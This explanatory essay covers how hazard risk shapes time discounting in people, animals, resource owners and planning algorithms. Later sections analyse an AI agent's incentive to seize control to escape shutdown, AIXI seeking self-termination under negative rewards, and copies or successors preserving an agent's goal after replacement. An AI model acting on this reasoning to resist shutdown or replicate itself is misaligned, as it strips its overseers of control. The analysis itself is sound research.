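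The weak point is that separate dice decided the two payments. Putting all the tokens on one date gave a student a 50% chance of getting nothing from them, while splitting them reduced that chance to 25%. Students put everything on one date in 80.7% of decisions when payment was certain but in only 26.1% when both payments were risky, possibly because they were spreading their risk. The standard model excludes this motive because it adds up utility date by date, but an agent that is risk-averse about the total has a reason to split.

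Cheung (2015), in *On the Elicitation of Time Preference under Conditions of Risk*, tested this by using a single draw for both payments, which reduced the effect by about half. The effect disappeared when people chose from a list of alternatives instead of dividing a budget. Miao and Zhong (2015), in *Separating Risk and Time Preference*, also varied how the two risks were related. They argued that their results support a model like Epstein and Zin's, which separates attitudes to risk from attitudes to uneven consumption, more than they support a preference for certainty. Epper and Fehr-Duda replied that probability weighting could explain the original results if people applied it to the whole stream of payments. The experiment shows that changing the risk changes choices that look like choices about time, but it is less clear how much of the change comes from a preference for certainty.

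Other experiments give conflicting evidence on whether risk removes present bias. Abdellaoui, Kemel and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Time and Risk Preferences in an Integrated Framework*, gave 100 students in Berlin choices between lotteries with prizes of up to 500 euros, paid immediately or after delays of up to a year. One student in ten received real money for a choice. Present bias persisted even though no option was certain. Reddinger (2025) had people allocate real work and found much stronger present bias when the consequence was certain. Work may be a better test than money, since a person can borrow against a future payment but can't easily move an unpleasant task to another time. The two findings are compatible if certainty strengthens present bias but isn't its only cause.

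A preference for certainty can also lead people to prefer later gains. In three studies, *Intertemporal Uncertainty Avoidance* kept average payoffs the same and found that people preferred both immediate gains and immediate losses when the future was uncertain. When the present was uncertain, they preferred to have both later. Ordinary impatience would lead people to want gains now and losses later in either case. A study published in September 2025, *The Effect of Immediacy and Delay on Affective Reactions*, suggests that risky outcomes are more sensitive to delay than certain ones, but Epper and Fehr-Duda list the opposite pattern among their seven findings.

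A more direct approach is to examine what people believe about delayed rewards. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* found that the longer the delay, the less likely people think they are to receive a reward, and that this decline follows a hyperbolic curve, as Sozou's theory would predict. However, people may adjust their stated beliefs to fit their impatience. *Thinking about neither death nor poverty affects delay discounting* prompted people to think about death and, in its replications, found no effect on how they discounted delayed rewards. This is only weak evidence against a role for mortality, since people can think about death without concluding that they are more likely to die soon.

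### When is it rational to stop waiting?

Most of these experiments state the delay and the reward. *Inference and preference in intertemporal choice* points out that people often know neither in everyday life. McGuire and Kable studied what happens when the delay is unknown and a person can give up at any time. In *Rational Temporal Predictions Can Underlie Apparent Failures to Delay Gratification* (2013), they argue that someone who starts waiting and then gives up may have good reasons for both decisions.

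Suppose a reward comes after either 10 or 100 seconds, with equal probability, and a person who gives up can start a new attempt immediately. Always waiting yields a reward every 55 seconds on average, while giving up after 10 seconds yields one every 20 seconds on average, because half of the attempts succeed. After 10 seconds without a reward, the current attempt will take another 90 seconds, but a new one has an even chance of paying off in 10.

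If the delay is instead equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20 seconds, the person should never give up, because the expected remaining wait falls from 10 seconds at the start to 5 seconds after 10 seconds have passed.

In *Decision Makers Calibrate Behavioral Persistence on the Basis of Time-Interval Experience* (2012), McGuire and Kable let people learn such patterns by experience. Participants waited longer when the delays had a firm upper limit than when a few of them were very long. This shows that people can adjust their patience to a risk without anyone telling them the probabilities. But the waits were short and the sums small, so the experiment is weak evidence about people who give up on a pension or a degree.

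Unlike the hazards that destroy a payoff, this risk never put the reward in danger. The person only changed their estimate of when it would arrive, as with Dasgupta and Maskin's blackbird. An observer who saw only the decision to quit could easily mistake it for a loss of self-control.

### Owners who may lose what they own

Owners of forests and mines face delays of years or decades, and the risk of loss in that time is large enough to matter. Reed (1984), in *The Effects of the Risk of Fire on the Optimal Rotation of a Forest*, derived the forestry rule described earlier, in which an owner deciding at what age to fell trees adds the constant rate of destructive fires to the discount rate.

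If the timber value of a stand of trees grows with the square of its age, its proportional growth rate at age t is 2/t. An owner with only one crop should fell it when this rate has dropped to the discount rate plus the annual fire risk. At a 3% discount rate, that happens at 67 years with no fire risk and at 50 years with a 1% annual risk. An owner who can replant for free after every felling or fire should cut sooner, at about 53 and 40 years respectively, because keeping old trees also delays the next crop.

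Political risk can have the same effect. Long (1975), in *Resource Extraction under the Uncertainty about Possible Nationalization*, studied a company that may lose its deposit to the state and found that the threat gives it a reason to extract faster. Suppose an owner has 100 units of oil to sell over two years, and the profit on the last unit sold in a year is 100 minus the number sold that year. At an interest rate of zero, the owner sells 50 units each year. With a 20% chance of seizure before the second year, the owner sells q units in the first year such that

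100 − q = 0.8·q,

which gives 55.6 units now and leaves 44.4 for later.

Reed and Long show what owners would do if they maximized expected profit and understood the risk, which isn't evidence of what owners actually do. Both also start with a resource that is ready to use, either standing trees or oil available to sell.

Now suppose the oil lies in an undeveloped field, where the owner must spend 100 today to earn 200 in five years. At an interest rate of zero, this is worth doing only if 200·exp(−5λ) is more than 100, which requires a hazard λ below ln(2)/5, or 13.9% a year. At a hazard of 20%, the owner empties existing wells faster and does not develop the new field. Output rises at first and then falls, because nothing replaces the old wells. Pumping faster from an existing field often requires new wells too, so the threat of seizure can slow extraction from the beginning.

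The same hazard therefore increases or reduces resource use, depending on how much the owner must spend first. Felling a mature forest takes little preparation, while replanting it takes an investment that pays off decades later. An owner who might lose the forest has reason to fell more and replant less, both of which reduce the amount of forest. In oil production, the two effects work in opposite directions.

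Bohn and Deacon (2000), in *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources*, tested this by comparing countries. They had no direct measure of the chance of confiscation, so they built an index of ownership security by estimating how a country's overall investment rate was related to its type of government and its record of political violence and instability. They then used the index to explain oil extraction and forest cover. Greater ownership risk was associated with less forest but slower oil extraction. For oil, the reluctance to invest seems to have had a larger effect than the incentive to sell quickly.

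This is the best evidence here on real owners, though it is a correlation between countries. Violence and bad government can hold back drilling in other ways, for example by driving out skilled workers or damaging pipelines. The index was also constructed using investment, so it probably picks up other things that discourage investment. These problems affect the size of the estimates more than the basic point, which is that an observer who judged owners' patience by how fast they extracted oil would conclude that the least secure owners were the most patient.

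### How much discounting can risk explain?

One way to judge is to calculate how large the hazard would have to be if risk were the only cause. The table's two choices between dollar amounts come from the scrub-jay study's introduction, which uses them to illustrate research on people. The hazards are calculated assuming that each agent is risk-neutral and weights outcomes by their probabilities.

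| Choice to be explained | Hazard needed | Chance of loss during the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Food loses 75% of its value to a pigeon in 1 second | 1.39 per second | 75% |
| 50 dollars now is as good as 100 in six months | 1.39 per year | 50% |
| 54 dollars now is as good as 55 in 117 days | 0.057 per year | 1.8% |
| Berlin students discount at 14% a year | 0.14 per year | 13% over a year |

A 1.8% chance that a promised payment will go astray is plausible. But many people prefer 50 dollars now to 100 in six months, and a 50% chance of non-payment is hard to believe when a university or another known institution has promised to pay. The estimate for the Berlin students also depends on the model of risk. Abdellaoui and colleagues found a discount rate of about 6% when they assumed that people weight outcomes by their probabilities, and 14% when they allowed for probability weighting. An actual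 13% chance of non-payment is also implausible, because the research institute that ran the payments guaranteed them.

Probability weighting can let a much smaller risk explain the same discount. With the function used for the guilders, a 1.9% chance of non-payment would account for the whole 14% discount over a year. Even with this weighting, it would take a 38% chance of non-payment to make 100 dollars in six months worth only 50 today. Small perceived risks could therefore explain much of people's moderate discounting over months, particularly their preference for money in hand, but not their steepest discounting. Known dangers explain almost none of the discounting by pigeons over a few seconds. Fire and confiscation can add several percentage points to an owner's discount rate without any psychological effect, if the owner really faces a hazard of that size.

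## How do planning algorithms take the risk into account?

The designer of a planning program has to write down how it values the future. This makes its treatment of risk easier to study than that of a pigeon or an oil company, which researchers can only infer from behaviour. To represent a constant hazard, the designer can include a chance of failure in the program's description of the world, or leave it out and lower the discount factor. Both methods produce the same plans as long as the agent's actions don't change the hazard.

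### Markov decision processes

Most such programs describe the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of the states the agent can be in, the actions it can take, the probability P(s′|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. For the two deposits, the process needs a starting state, in which the agent picks a site, and a state for each year of waiting at either site. Every reward is zero except the 100 or 1,000 units at the end.

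A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The value of a state, V(s), is the average discounted reward that the agent will collect from there under the best policy. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ·Σ P(s′|s,a)·V(s′) ],

where the sum runs over all possible next states. A program can start with any guess at the values and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the values settle if γ is below 1. Reinforcement learning uses the same framework when the program doesn't know the probabilities or rewards in advance.

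Schultheis and colleagues give several reasons for including the discount factor γ. Without it, the total reward in an endless task may be infinite. Discounting also makes the agent prefer short routes, which save time and energy, and it can represent the chance that the task ends.

### Discounting as a chance of stopping

To see why γ can represent that chance, start with a process that has no discounting. Add an end state that the agent can never leave and in which every reward is zero. Then multiply each of the original transition probabilities by γ and let the remaining probability, 1−γ, lead to the end state. The value of any other state is now

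V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ·Σ P(s′|s,a)·V(s′) + (1−γ)·V(end) ].

Since V(end) is zero, the last term drops out and leaves the Bellman equation with discount factor γ. The two processes therefore have the same values and the same best policies. This extends the earlier result for a single delayed payoff to sequences of decisions.

Models of processes that may stop predate most work on planning programs. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, introduced games in which two players' moves determine both the reward and the chances of reaching each next state. *Stochastic games* (Solan and Vieille, 2015) describes this as the first general dynamic model of a game. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* notes that Shapley required play to end eventually with probability 1. If the chance of stopping is the same after every move, such a game is equivalent to an endless one with discounting. *On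 Terminating Stochastic Games* treats the end of play as arrival in an absorbing state, like the end state above, and points out that the game becomes a special kind of Markov decision process when one player has no influence.

Discounting and random stopping are equivalent only on average. With a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.9, the discounted total is always 10. In the stopping process, the total also averages 10, but its standard deviation is about 9.5, and one run in ten ends after a single reward. An agent that is risk-averse about its total reward would therefore value the stopping process less.

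### How far ahead does the agent look?

The stopping process pays 1/(1−γ) rewards on average before it ends, and this number is the effective horizon.

| γ | Effective horizon | Steps for a reward's weight to halve | Steps that hold 99% of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 458 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 4,603 |

More than a third of the total weight lies beyond the horizon of 1/(1−γ) steps, so a program that plans only that far ahead ignores a good part of a steady income. Much further out, a reward must be enormous to matter. At a γ of 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away must be about 23,000 times as large as an immediate one to be worth as much.

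The effect of a discount factor also depends on how long each step lasts. A γ of 0.99 gives a horizon of 100 steps, which is a century if a step is a year and less than two minutes if it is a second. A designer who divides yearly steps into months has to raise γ from 0.99 to about 0.9992 to keep the agent's preferences unchanged.

### Why the zero point matters

The end state gives a reward of zero, and whether that is good or bad depends on the other rewards. If the chance of stopping at each step is 1−γ whatever the agent does, then whether stopping is good or bad doesn't affect its choices. For example, subtracting 2 from every reward before the end lowers the value of every policy by 2/(1−γ), so the ranking of policies stays the same.

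The ranking can change if an action affects when the process stops. Suppose γ is 0.9, continuing earns 1 per step, and the agent can also end the process immediately. Continuing is worth 10 and ending is worth 0. After the designer subtracts 2 from every reward, continuing is worth −10 and ending is still worth 0, so the agent ends the process as soon as it can.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found this effect in AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run exactly. AIXI considers every computable environment and gives more weight to simpler ones. Its probabilities for what it will observe next can add up to less than 1. Martin et al. interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying before the next observation. They prove that an agent that maximizes expected reward acts exactly as if death were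 a permanent state with zero reward, even though nobody programmed such a state.

Martin and colleagues consider a version of the agent that knows its environment. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the agent avoids any action that would certainly kill it, but if all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. A designer can prevent this reversal by adding an explicit death state and shifting its reward along with the others. Martin and colleagues suggest that the reversal might serve as a safety device, because an agent that wants to end itself might do so once it became capable enough, before it became dangerous, though they admit that such an agent would also be a safety risk.

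AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is, but it can learn only from the steps it survives. Suppose an agent thinks its surroundings are equally likely to be completely safe or to carry a 10% risk of death per step. If it survives twenty steps, the probability it assigns to the dangerous case falls to 0.9^20/(1 + 0.9^20), or 10.8%, and its estimate of the risk on the next step falls from 5% to 1.1%. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk on the path it is taking goes to zero over time, even if the true risk does not. Sozou's agent also lowers its estimate after every safe year. This reasoning is correct given the agent's prior, but the few agents that survive for long in a dangerous place will badly underestimate the danger.

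The agent is reassured only about risks it has taken. An AIXI agent that always avoids a cliff gathers no evidence that jumping is safe, and may go on believing that a jump would kill it.

### Errors in the agent's own model

The probabilities in a planning program usually come from data, so they contain errors, and small errors add up over a long plan. Suppose the model's estimate of an immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state is never off by more than d. The first step contributes an error of up to d, the next up to γd, and so on, for a total of at most

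d + γd + γ²d + … = d/(1−γ).

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) proves this bound. The one-step error d can grow with the horizon, because a mistake about the next state affects all the rewards predicted after it. If rewards lie between 0 and R, and the model assigns a fraction ε of the probability to the wrong next states, d can be as large as γεR/(1−γ). The error in the value can then reach γεR/(1−γ)².

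Suppose an agent earns 1 unit per step, but its model leaves out a 1% chance per step of a breakdown after which it earns nothing.

| γ | Value according to the model | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50.3 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 91.0 |

The same small omission hardly matters at a horizon of ten steps but makes the estimate eleven times too high at a horizon of a thousand. The general bound is much looser, and at a γ of 0.999 it allows an error of 9,990 units, about ten times the most the agent could earn.

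An error that affects all plans equally would not change the agent's choice. When errors differ between plans, the agent often picks one whose value it has overestimated, because it picks the plan that looks best. If ten plans are equally good and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the agent will overestimate the plan it picks by about 1.5 standard deviations on average. With a thousand plans, it will overestimate by about 3.2 standard deviations.

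### Planning with a lower discount factor than the true one

Jiang and colleagues show that an agent with a poor model can do better by planning less far ahead. The agent treats its estimated model as correct and finds the best policy for a discount factor, γ, that is lower than the one that defines success, γ_true. The researchers then judge that policy by γ_true in the real environment.

Let n be the number of times the program has observed the result of each action in each state. If the program knows the rewards, then with 95% probability its loss compared with the best possible policy is at most

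R·(γ_true − γ)/((1−γ_true)(1−γ)) + (2R/(1−γ)²)·√( ln(40·M)/(2n) ),

where M is the number of states times the number of actions times the number of policies that could be optimal at γ. The first term is the cost of looking less far ahead, and it falls to zero as γ approaches γ_true. The second comes from errors in the model. It rises with γ and shrinks as data accumulate, so the γ with the lowest bound lies somewhere in between and moves towards γ_true as n grows.

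A lower γ also helps by reducing the number of policies that could be optimal. At a γ of zero, only the immediate reward counts, so (barring ties) the same policy is optimal whatever the transition probabilities are. As γ approaches 1, far more policies are optimal under some set of probabilities. With ten states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 policies could be optimal. With fewer candidates, the program has fewer chances to choose a policy that looks good only because of errors in its data.

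To test the theory, the researchers generated 1,000 random decision processes of this size with γ_true at 0.99. For each one they drew 1,000 datasets at each of several sizes, from 5 to 50 runs of ten steps, and found the γ that gave the smallest loss. The best γ rose with the amount of data, but on average it stayed below about 0.65, which corresponds to a horizon of less than three steps, compared with a hundred for γ_true.

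Such a short horizon probably worked only because the processes were random. Each action led to one of five randomly chosen states, so the effects of a choice faded within a few steps and planning further ahead helped little. In a mining project whose only payoff comes after twenty years, a three-year horizon would be useless no matter how poor the data were.

The researchers found the same pattern in a harder problem, where a simulated robot searches a map for valuable rocks. The program had an accurate model but could only sample a limited number of possible futures. An intermediate planning depth always worked best, and the best depth increased when the program could sample more futures.

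An agent that plans this way would look impatient because it ignores predictions it can't make well, which improves its choices. It has no extra pure time preference and doesn't expect to lose anything. Its implicit discount rate falls as it gathers data, even if the environment gets no safer.

### Planning for the worst case

A cautious designer might assume that errors in the model will always turn out badly. Suppose each transition follows the model with probability 1−ε, and with probability ε could lead anywhere. If the agent plans for the worst state, its values satisfy

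V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ(1−ε)·Σ P(s′|s,a)·V(s′) + γε·V_min ],

where V_min is the value of the worst state. If that state is worth zero, the last term disappears, and what remains is the Bellman equation with a discount factor of γ(1−ε). The agent plans exactly as if it discounted more steeply. With γ at 0.99 and ε at 5%, its discount factor is 0.94 and its effective horizon drops from 100 steps to about 17.

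Hu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove more generally that the best policy stays the same even if the worst state is not worth zero. The last term is still the same for every action, so it shifts all values by the same constant, γε·V_min/(1−γ(1−ε)). The choice of zero point does not matter here because no action can change ε.

An agent with no pure time preference that plans this way values the near deposit at 100·(1−ε) units and the far one at 1,000·(1−ε)^20. It switches to the near deposit when ε exceeds 11.4% a year, even if both deposits are perfectly safe. To an observer, this looks the same as a response to a hazard of 12.1%, but the remedy is a better survey rather than a guard at the site.

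In the analysis by Hu and colleagues, the appropriate ε shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of data, so four times as much data would halve it. Reducing ε from 20% to 10% raises the value of the near deposit from 80 to 90 units and that of the far deposit from 11.5 to 121.6, so the agent switches to the far one.

The result requires ε to be the same for every state and action. Someone who has surveyed the far site thoroughly but hardly knows the near one should distrust the near forecast more. A single discount factor can't do this, because it always reduces later rewards more. A designer could use a different factor for each transition, which Hu and colleagues suggest as future work.

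They tested lower discount factors in offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a fixed record of past behaviour and cannot try anything out, so errors in its predictions are especially hard to correct. The tasks used simulated robots, with scores from roughly 0 to 100. The walking robot and the running robot learned from 50 runs of moderately skilled behaviour, in some cases mixed with 100 fragments of random behaviour. The robot hand learned from expert behaviour.

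| Task | Score with γ = 0.99 | Score with a lower γ |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, no random behaviour | 62.0 | 52.2 |
| Walker, with random behaviour | 2.1 | 46.6 |
| Running robot, with random behaviour | 47.3 | 46.1 |
| Robot hand opening a door | 2.2 | 106.4 |
| Robot hand moving an object | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The lower γ (0.9 for the door and 0.95 for the rest) helped a lot in some cases, made little difference in others, and made the walker perform worse when its data were clean. The walker and the running robot used TD3+BC, a method that already keeps a program close to the recorded behaviour. In these two cases a lower γ mostly helps as Jiang and colleagues describe, by preventing the program from overfitting to scarce or poor data.

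Hu and colleagues present the robot-hand results as evidence that a lower γ can supply pessimism without any other safeguard. The test doesn't fully isolate the effect of a lower γ, because the program also used 50 separate value estimates, and they list methods based on such groups of estimates among the existing ways to make offline learning cautious. They also chose a different γ for the door task, and each result is an average of only three training runs. The proof that steeper discounting is equivalent to this kind of pessimism doesn't depend on these experiments, but it is less certain that pessimism explains the improvements. They acknowledge that a lower γ alone does worse than the best offline methods of the time.

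### The training discount and the trained system's preferences

A program that plans with the Bellman equation uses the discount factor, γ, every time it makes a decision. In a trained system, γ determines how much credit an action receives for later rewards during training, and so which behaviour the training strengthens. Afterwards, the system may be only a neural network that turns situations into actions, with no discount factor in it. Designers also choose γ for reasons unrelated to what they want the system to value. Fedus and colleagues point out that the size of γ affects how stable the learning is, and that some developers treat it as just another setting to tune.

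A low γ in training need not produce a short-sighted system. If the training tasks never force a choice between an earlier and a later reward, a γ of 0.9 and one of 0.99 may strengthen the same behaviour. A γ of 1 doesn't guarantee a far-sighted system either, because training usually takes place in episodes, and nothing after an episode ends can affect the reward. In an episode of fixed length, payoffs have full weight until the last step and none beyond it, like a survival function that stays at 1 until a known date and then drops to 0.

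The choice of γ matters more when tasks are long, as they can be for agents built on language models. Suppose an agent receives a single reward when it completes a task. With γ at 1, the first step of a 1,000-step solution gets as much credit as the first step of a 10-step solution. With γ at 0.999, the first step of the longer solution gets 37% as much, and with γ at 0.99, about one twenty-thousandth. A developer who wants the agent to learn long tasks therefore has good reason to keep γ at 1 or very close to 1.

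If speed also matters, the developer can subtract a small amount from the agent's reward at each step. But this makes the reward for ordinary steps negative, and an agent that estimates a low chance of finishing may learn to give up early, much as AIXI seeks death when its rewards are negative. A language model also learns from human writing before this kind of training, so any preference it shows for earlier or later results may come from that text rather than from γ.

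Even for an ideal planner, an observer cannot infer γ from behaviour without knowing what the planner believes. Jiang and colleagues prove that any policy that is optimal at one discount factor is also optimal at any higher one, given suitable transition probabilities. Their proof slows down the agent's model of the world. For example, suppose an agent has a γ of 0.9, and its model is changed so that at each step nothing happens with probability 0.91 and the original transition happens with probability 0.09. An agent that believes this slower model and has a γ of 0.99 will make the same choices as the first agent. It looks ten times as far ahead, but it expects each event to take about eleven times as long on average.

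Changing the risk separated impatience from caution in the two-deposit example, but this test may not work on a trained system. Suppose designers train one system with a γ of 0.9 in a safe world, and another with a γ of 1 in a world where every step has a 10% chance of ending the episode. By the stopping argument, training favours the same behaviour in both. If neither system has ever received a signal about how dangerous its surroundings are, neither will have learned to respond to a guarantee of safety, and both may keep choosing the near deposit. The test would be more informative for a system trained under many different hazards, with information about each given in advance, because training would have favoured responding to that information.

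## What if the agent can lower the risk, or act before it strikes?

In most of the examples so far, the agent has had to accept the hazard it faces. But a mining company can hire guards, a forester can cut firebreaks, and a computer user can keep backups. An agent can also hurry to collect its payoff before the danger arrives. In both cases, future risk leads the agent to do more now.

### What is protection worth?

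Suppose an agent earns r units a year until a disaster with constant annual hazard λ ends its income. The income lasts 1/λ years on average, so without pure time preference its expected value is r/λ. If r is 10, the income is worth 100 units at a hazard of 10% and 200 at 5%. The agent would therefore give up as much as 100 units, or ten years' income, to halve the hazard permanently from 10%. This holds even if the agent values only the income and not its own survival.

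Now add a 30% hazard that nothing can remove. The income is worth 10/0.40, or 25 units, without the protection and 10/0.35, or 28.6 units, with it. The same protection is now worth only 3.6 units. In general, lowering a total hazard Λ by an amount d adds

r·d/(Λ·(Λ−d))

to the value of the income, so the value of a small cut falls roughly with the square of the total hazard. A pure time preference of 30% would have the same effect as the irremovable hazard.

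The agent therefore has reason to spend on security when it can reduce a danger, but less reason when it also faces dangers it can't reduce. This also holds when it spends on security every year. Suppose the agent spends s of its 10 units each year on security, which lowers the removable hazard to 10%/(1+s). If there is no other danger, it does best to spend 4.5 units. With the 30% background hazard, it does best to spend only 0.6. If the removable hazard then quadruples at every level of spending, the best amount rises to 1.7.

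Health economists call the same problem competing risks. Dow, Philipson and colleagues (1997), in *Health investment complementarities under competing risks*, note that protection against one cause of death is worth little to someone who will soon die of another. If the agent faces two separate hazards of 10%, its income is worth 50 units. Halving one hazard adds 16.7 units, and halving the other as well adds another 33.3. Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin (1999), in *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks*, argue that judging a vaccination programme only by its effect on the target disease may therefore underestimate its benefits. Fwu-Ranq Chang showed that protections reinforce one another only under certain conditions, and that some may otherwise act as substitutes.

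Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, applies similar reasoning to an AI agent that people may shut down. The agent earns 1 unit per step, has a discount factor γ, and faces a probability p of shutdown at each step. It can remove this risk permanently by seizing control, which takes one step and always succeeds. The most it would pay to do so is

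γ/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−p)).

With γ at 0.99 and p at 1%, that is 48.75 units. With γ at 0.9 and p at 10%, it is 3.74. With γ at 0.9 and p at 1%, the formula gives −0.17, so the agent would not seize control even if doing so required only the lost step. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 has the same effect as adding an unavoidable 9.1% chance per step that everything ends, so a background risk of that size can remove the agent's incentive to escape a 1% risk.

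### Does a greater danger make prevention more worthwhile?

The philosopher David Thorstad has examined how much it is worth to lower the risk of human extinction. His *High risk, low reward* begins with a simple model in which every century that humanity survives has the same value v and carries the same extinction risk r. If people reduce this century's risk by a fraction f, they raise the chance of survival by f·r. Surviving the century is worth v/r on average, including all the later centuries it makes possible. The gain is the product of the two, f·v, which doesn't depend on r, so halving a risk of 20% is worth as much as halving a risk of 2%.

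The answer is different for other kinds of protection. The first three rows of the table apply Thorstad's formulas to an agent that earns 10 units each year it survives, and the last row adds a protection that reduces any risk to the same low level.

| Effect of the protection | Gain at 2% risk | Gain at 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts the risk by a tenth for one year | 1 | 1 |
| Cuts the risk by one percentage point for one year | 5 | 0.5 |
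| Cuts the risk by a tenth permanently | 55.6 | 5.6 |
| Cuts the risk to 1% permanently | 500 | 950 |

Only the last kind of protection, a cut in risk to 1%, is worth more to the agent in greater danger. It gives both agents the same prospects, so the agent whose prospects were worse gains more. After a small cut, that agent is still almost as likely to die soon as it was before, so it has little future to enjoy.

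Thorstad notes that small cuts in risk become valuable again if the danger is high now but will soon fall to a low level. Suppose the agent's risk is 20% for five years and 1% after that. Cutting the first year's risk by a tenth is worth 8.8 units, compared with 1 if the risk stayed at 20%, because the agent has much more to gain from surviving the dangerous years. Thorstad doubts that humanity is in this position. The assumption seems easier to defend for a new company or an untested machine, whose early hazards often pass.

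Background risk can also greatly change a practical estimate. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, re-examines a calculation by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie about spending 250 billion dollars to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. In their most favourable case, a biological catastrophe has a 2% chance of ending humanity each century, and the spending saves a year of life for 12.5 cents. They assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years. If the total extinction risk is 20% per century, the same spending costs 50 dollars per year of life, 400 times as much.

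Growiec and Prettner go further in *The Paradox of Doom*, and claim that a greater threat of extinction weakens the incentive to prevent it. A selfish person in their model, as described earlier, discounts at the combined risk of extinction, M, and individual death, m, and so gives the next period a weight of (1−M)(1−m). The head of a family who cares equally about all its members, present and future, also counts births. If b is the birth rate, the weight becomes

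(1−M)(1−m)(1+b).

When births replace deaths, (1−m)(1+b) equals 1, leaving only 1−M. With m at 2% a year and M at 0.5%, the selfish person discounts at 2.5% and the head of the family at 0.5%. Growiec and Prettner also consider the point of view of a gene, which a child inherits with a probability of about one half. They account for this by raising 1+b to a power α between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, the discount rate is 1.5%, so children offset only part of the risk of death.

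Growiec and Prettner say that families can hedge against individual deaths but not against extinction. When people die at different times, the survivors can raise the next generation, but extinction leaves no survivors. Growiec and Prettner quote the economist Arthur Robson, who argued that a gamble each individual faces separately is better than an identical one that everyone faces together.

The formula is less clear-cut, because M and m enter it in the same way. If the birth rate stays the same, raising the death rate from 2% to 3% increases the family's discount rate from 0.5% to about 1.5%, and so does raising the extinction risk by one percentage point. Population growth of 0.5% a year would even cancel the original extinction risk, because larger populations in the futures where humanity survives would make up, on average, for the futures where it doesn't. The two risks differ only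 if we assume that births keep up with deaths, which can't happen after extinction.

Their claim about prevention is weaker. They fix M from the start and do not model spending on prevention. They find that a higher M makes people more impatient, and infer that people will therefore invest less in avoiding extinction. They make an exception for interventions that people believe will lower the risk. But anyone who considers paying for prevention presumably believes it might work, so the exception covers most of the cases that matter. Their earlier paper, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), adds a constant background risk of extinction to the discount rate, but treats the risk from advanced AI separately, as dependent on whether people choose to adopt it.

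The paradox can occur when protection is delayed. Suppose the protection in the last row of the table takes twenty years to build, and the agent faces the full risk until it is finished. With continuous hazards, the agent at 2% values the finished protection at 500 units and has a 67% chance of surviving to use it, so starting the work is worth 335 units. The agent at 20% values it at 950 units but has only a 1.8% chance of surviving that long, so starting is worth 17 units. If the work takes less than about three and a half years, the agent in greater danger has more reason to start. Growiec and Prettner's argument therefore applies only to slow or partial remedies.

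### Could copies or successors stand in for descendants?

An artificial agent may also have a goal that concerns the world after its own end. Suppose it wants someone, not necessarily itself, to exploit the far deposit of 1,000 units in twenty years. Its hazard of 15% a year comes entirely from its own destruction, so alone it has a 5% chance of lasting until then. If it makes ten copies of itself that face independent hazards, there is a 40% chance that at least one will last, so the far deposit is worth 400 units and the agent should wait for it.

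Copies alone do not remove the discount, because they disappear one by one. Over long periods, having ten copies instead of one is only about as good as shortening the wait by ln(10)/0.15, or 15 years. Replacing lost copies, as births replace deaths in a family, helps much more. If there are just two copies, and the survivor restores a lost one within a month on average, it takes about 277 years on average before both are missing at once, which is a hazard of less than 0.4% a year.

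The calculation holds only if the copies fail independently. Copies of a program share its flaws, and an operator who decides to withdraw the program will probably withdraw all of them. If 5 percentage points of the 15% hazard come from events that destroy every copy at once, the hazard cannot fall below 5%, however many copies there are. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) describes a scenario by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in which many AI systems fail together and people cannot recover. The paper focuses on the danger to people, but systems similar enough to fail together would also be poor backups for one another.

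A successor with somewhat different goals partly protects an agent against the loss from being replaced, as children partly protect a gene against the death of its carrier. If an agent faces replacement at a rate of 10% a year, and each successor preserves 90% of the value that the agent's goal would have produced, the earlier formula for partial losses gives a discount rate of 1%. If each preserves half, the rate is 5%. A developer who replaces an agent because of its goals will choose a successor that keeps few or none of them, so the discount rate will be close to the full 10%.

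The agent could also delegate the work to a person or a company. It would then face the delegate's hazard instead of its own, plus the chance that the delegate loses interest. Neither delegation nor copying protects the deposit. For the earlier agent, only 2 points of the 15% hazard came from its own destruction, so even perfect copies would not change its choice.

### When is the best moment to act?

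Instead of reducing a hazard, an agent can try to get what it wants before the hazard strikes. Suppose it has one chance to claim a resource, and preparing for t years gives it a probability of success of 1 − exp(−at), where a measures how quickly preparation helps. While it prepares, something may end the opportunity at a constant rate λ. The chance that the agent both gets to make its attempt and succeeds is

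exp(−λt)·(1 − exp(−at)).

Waiting a little longer helps as long as the added chance of success outweighs the added danger. The two balance when a·exp(−at) = λ·(1 − exp(−at)), which gives

t = ln(1 + a/λ)/a.

At this moment the attempt has a probability of success of a/(a+λ). The table uses a = 0.2.

| Hazard per year | Best time to act | Chance that the attempt succeeds | Chance that the agent lasts long enough to try | Overall chance of success |
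|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.0 years | 80% | 67% | 54% |
| 10% | 5.5 years | 67% | 58% | 38% |
| 20% | 3.5 years | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 40% | 2.0 years | 33% | 44% | 15% |

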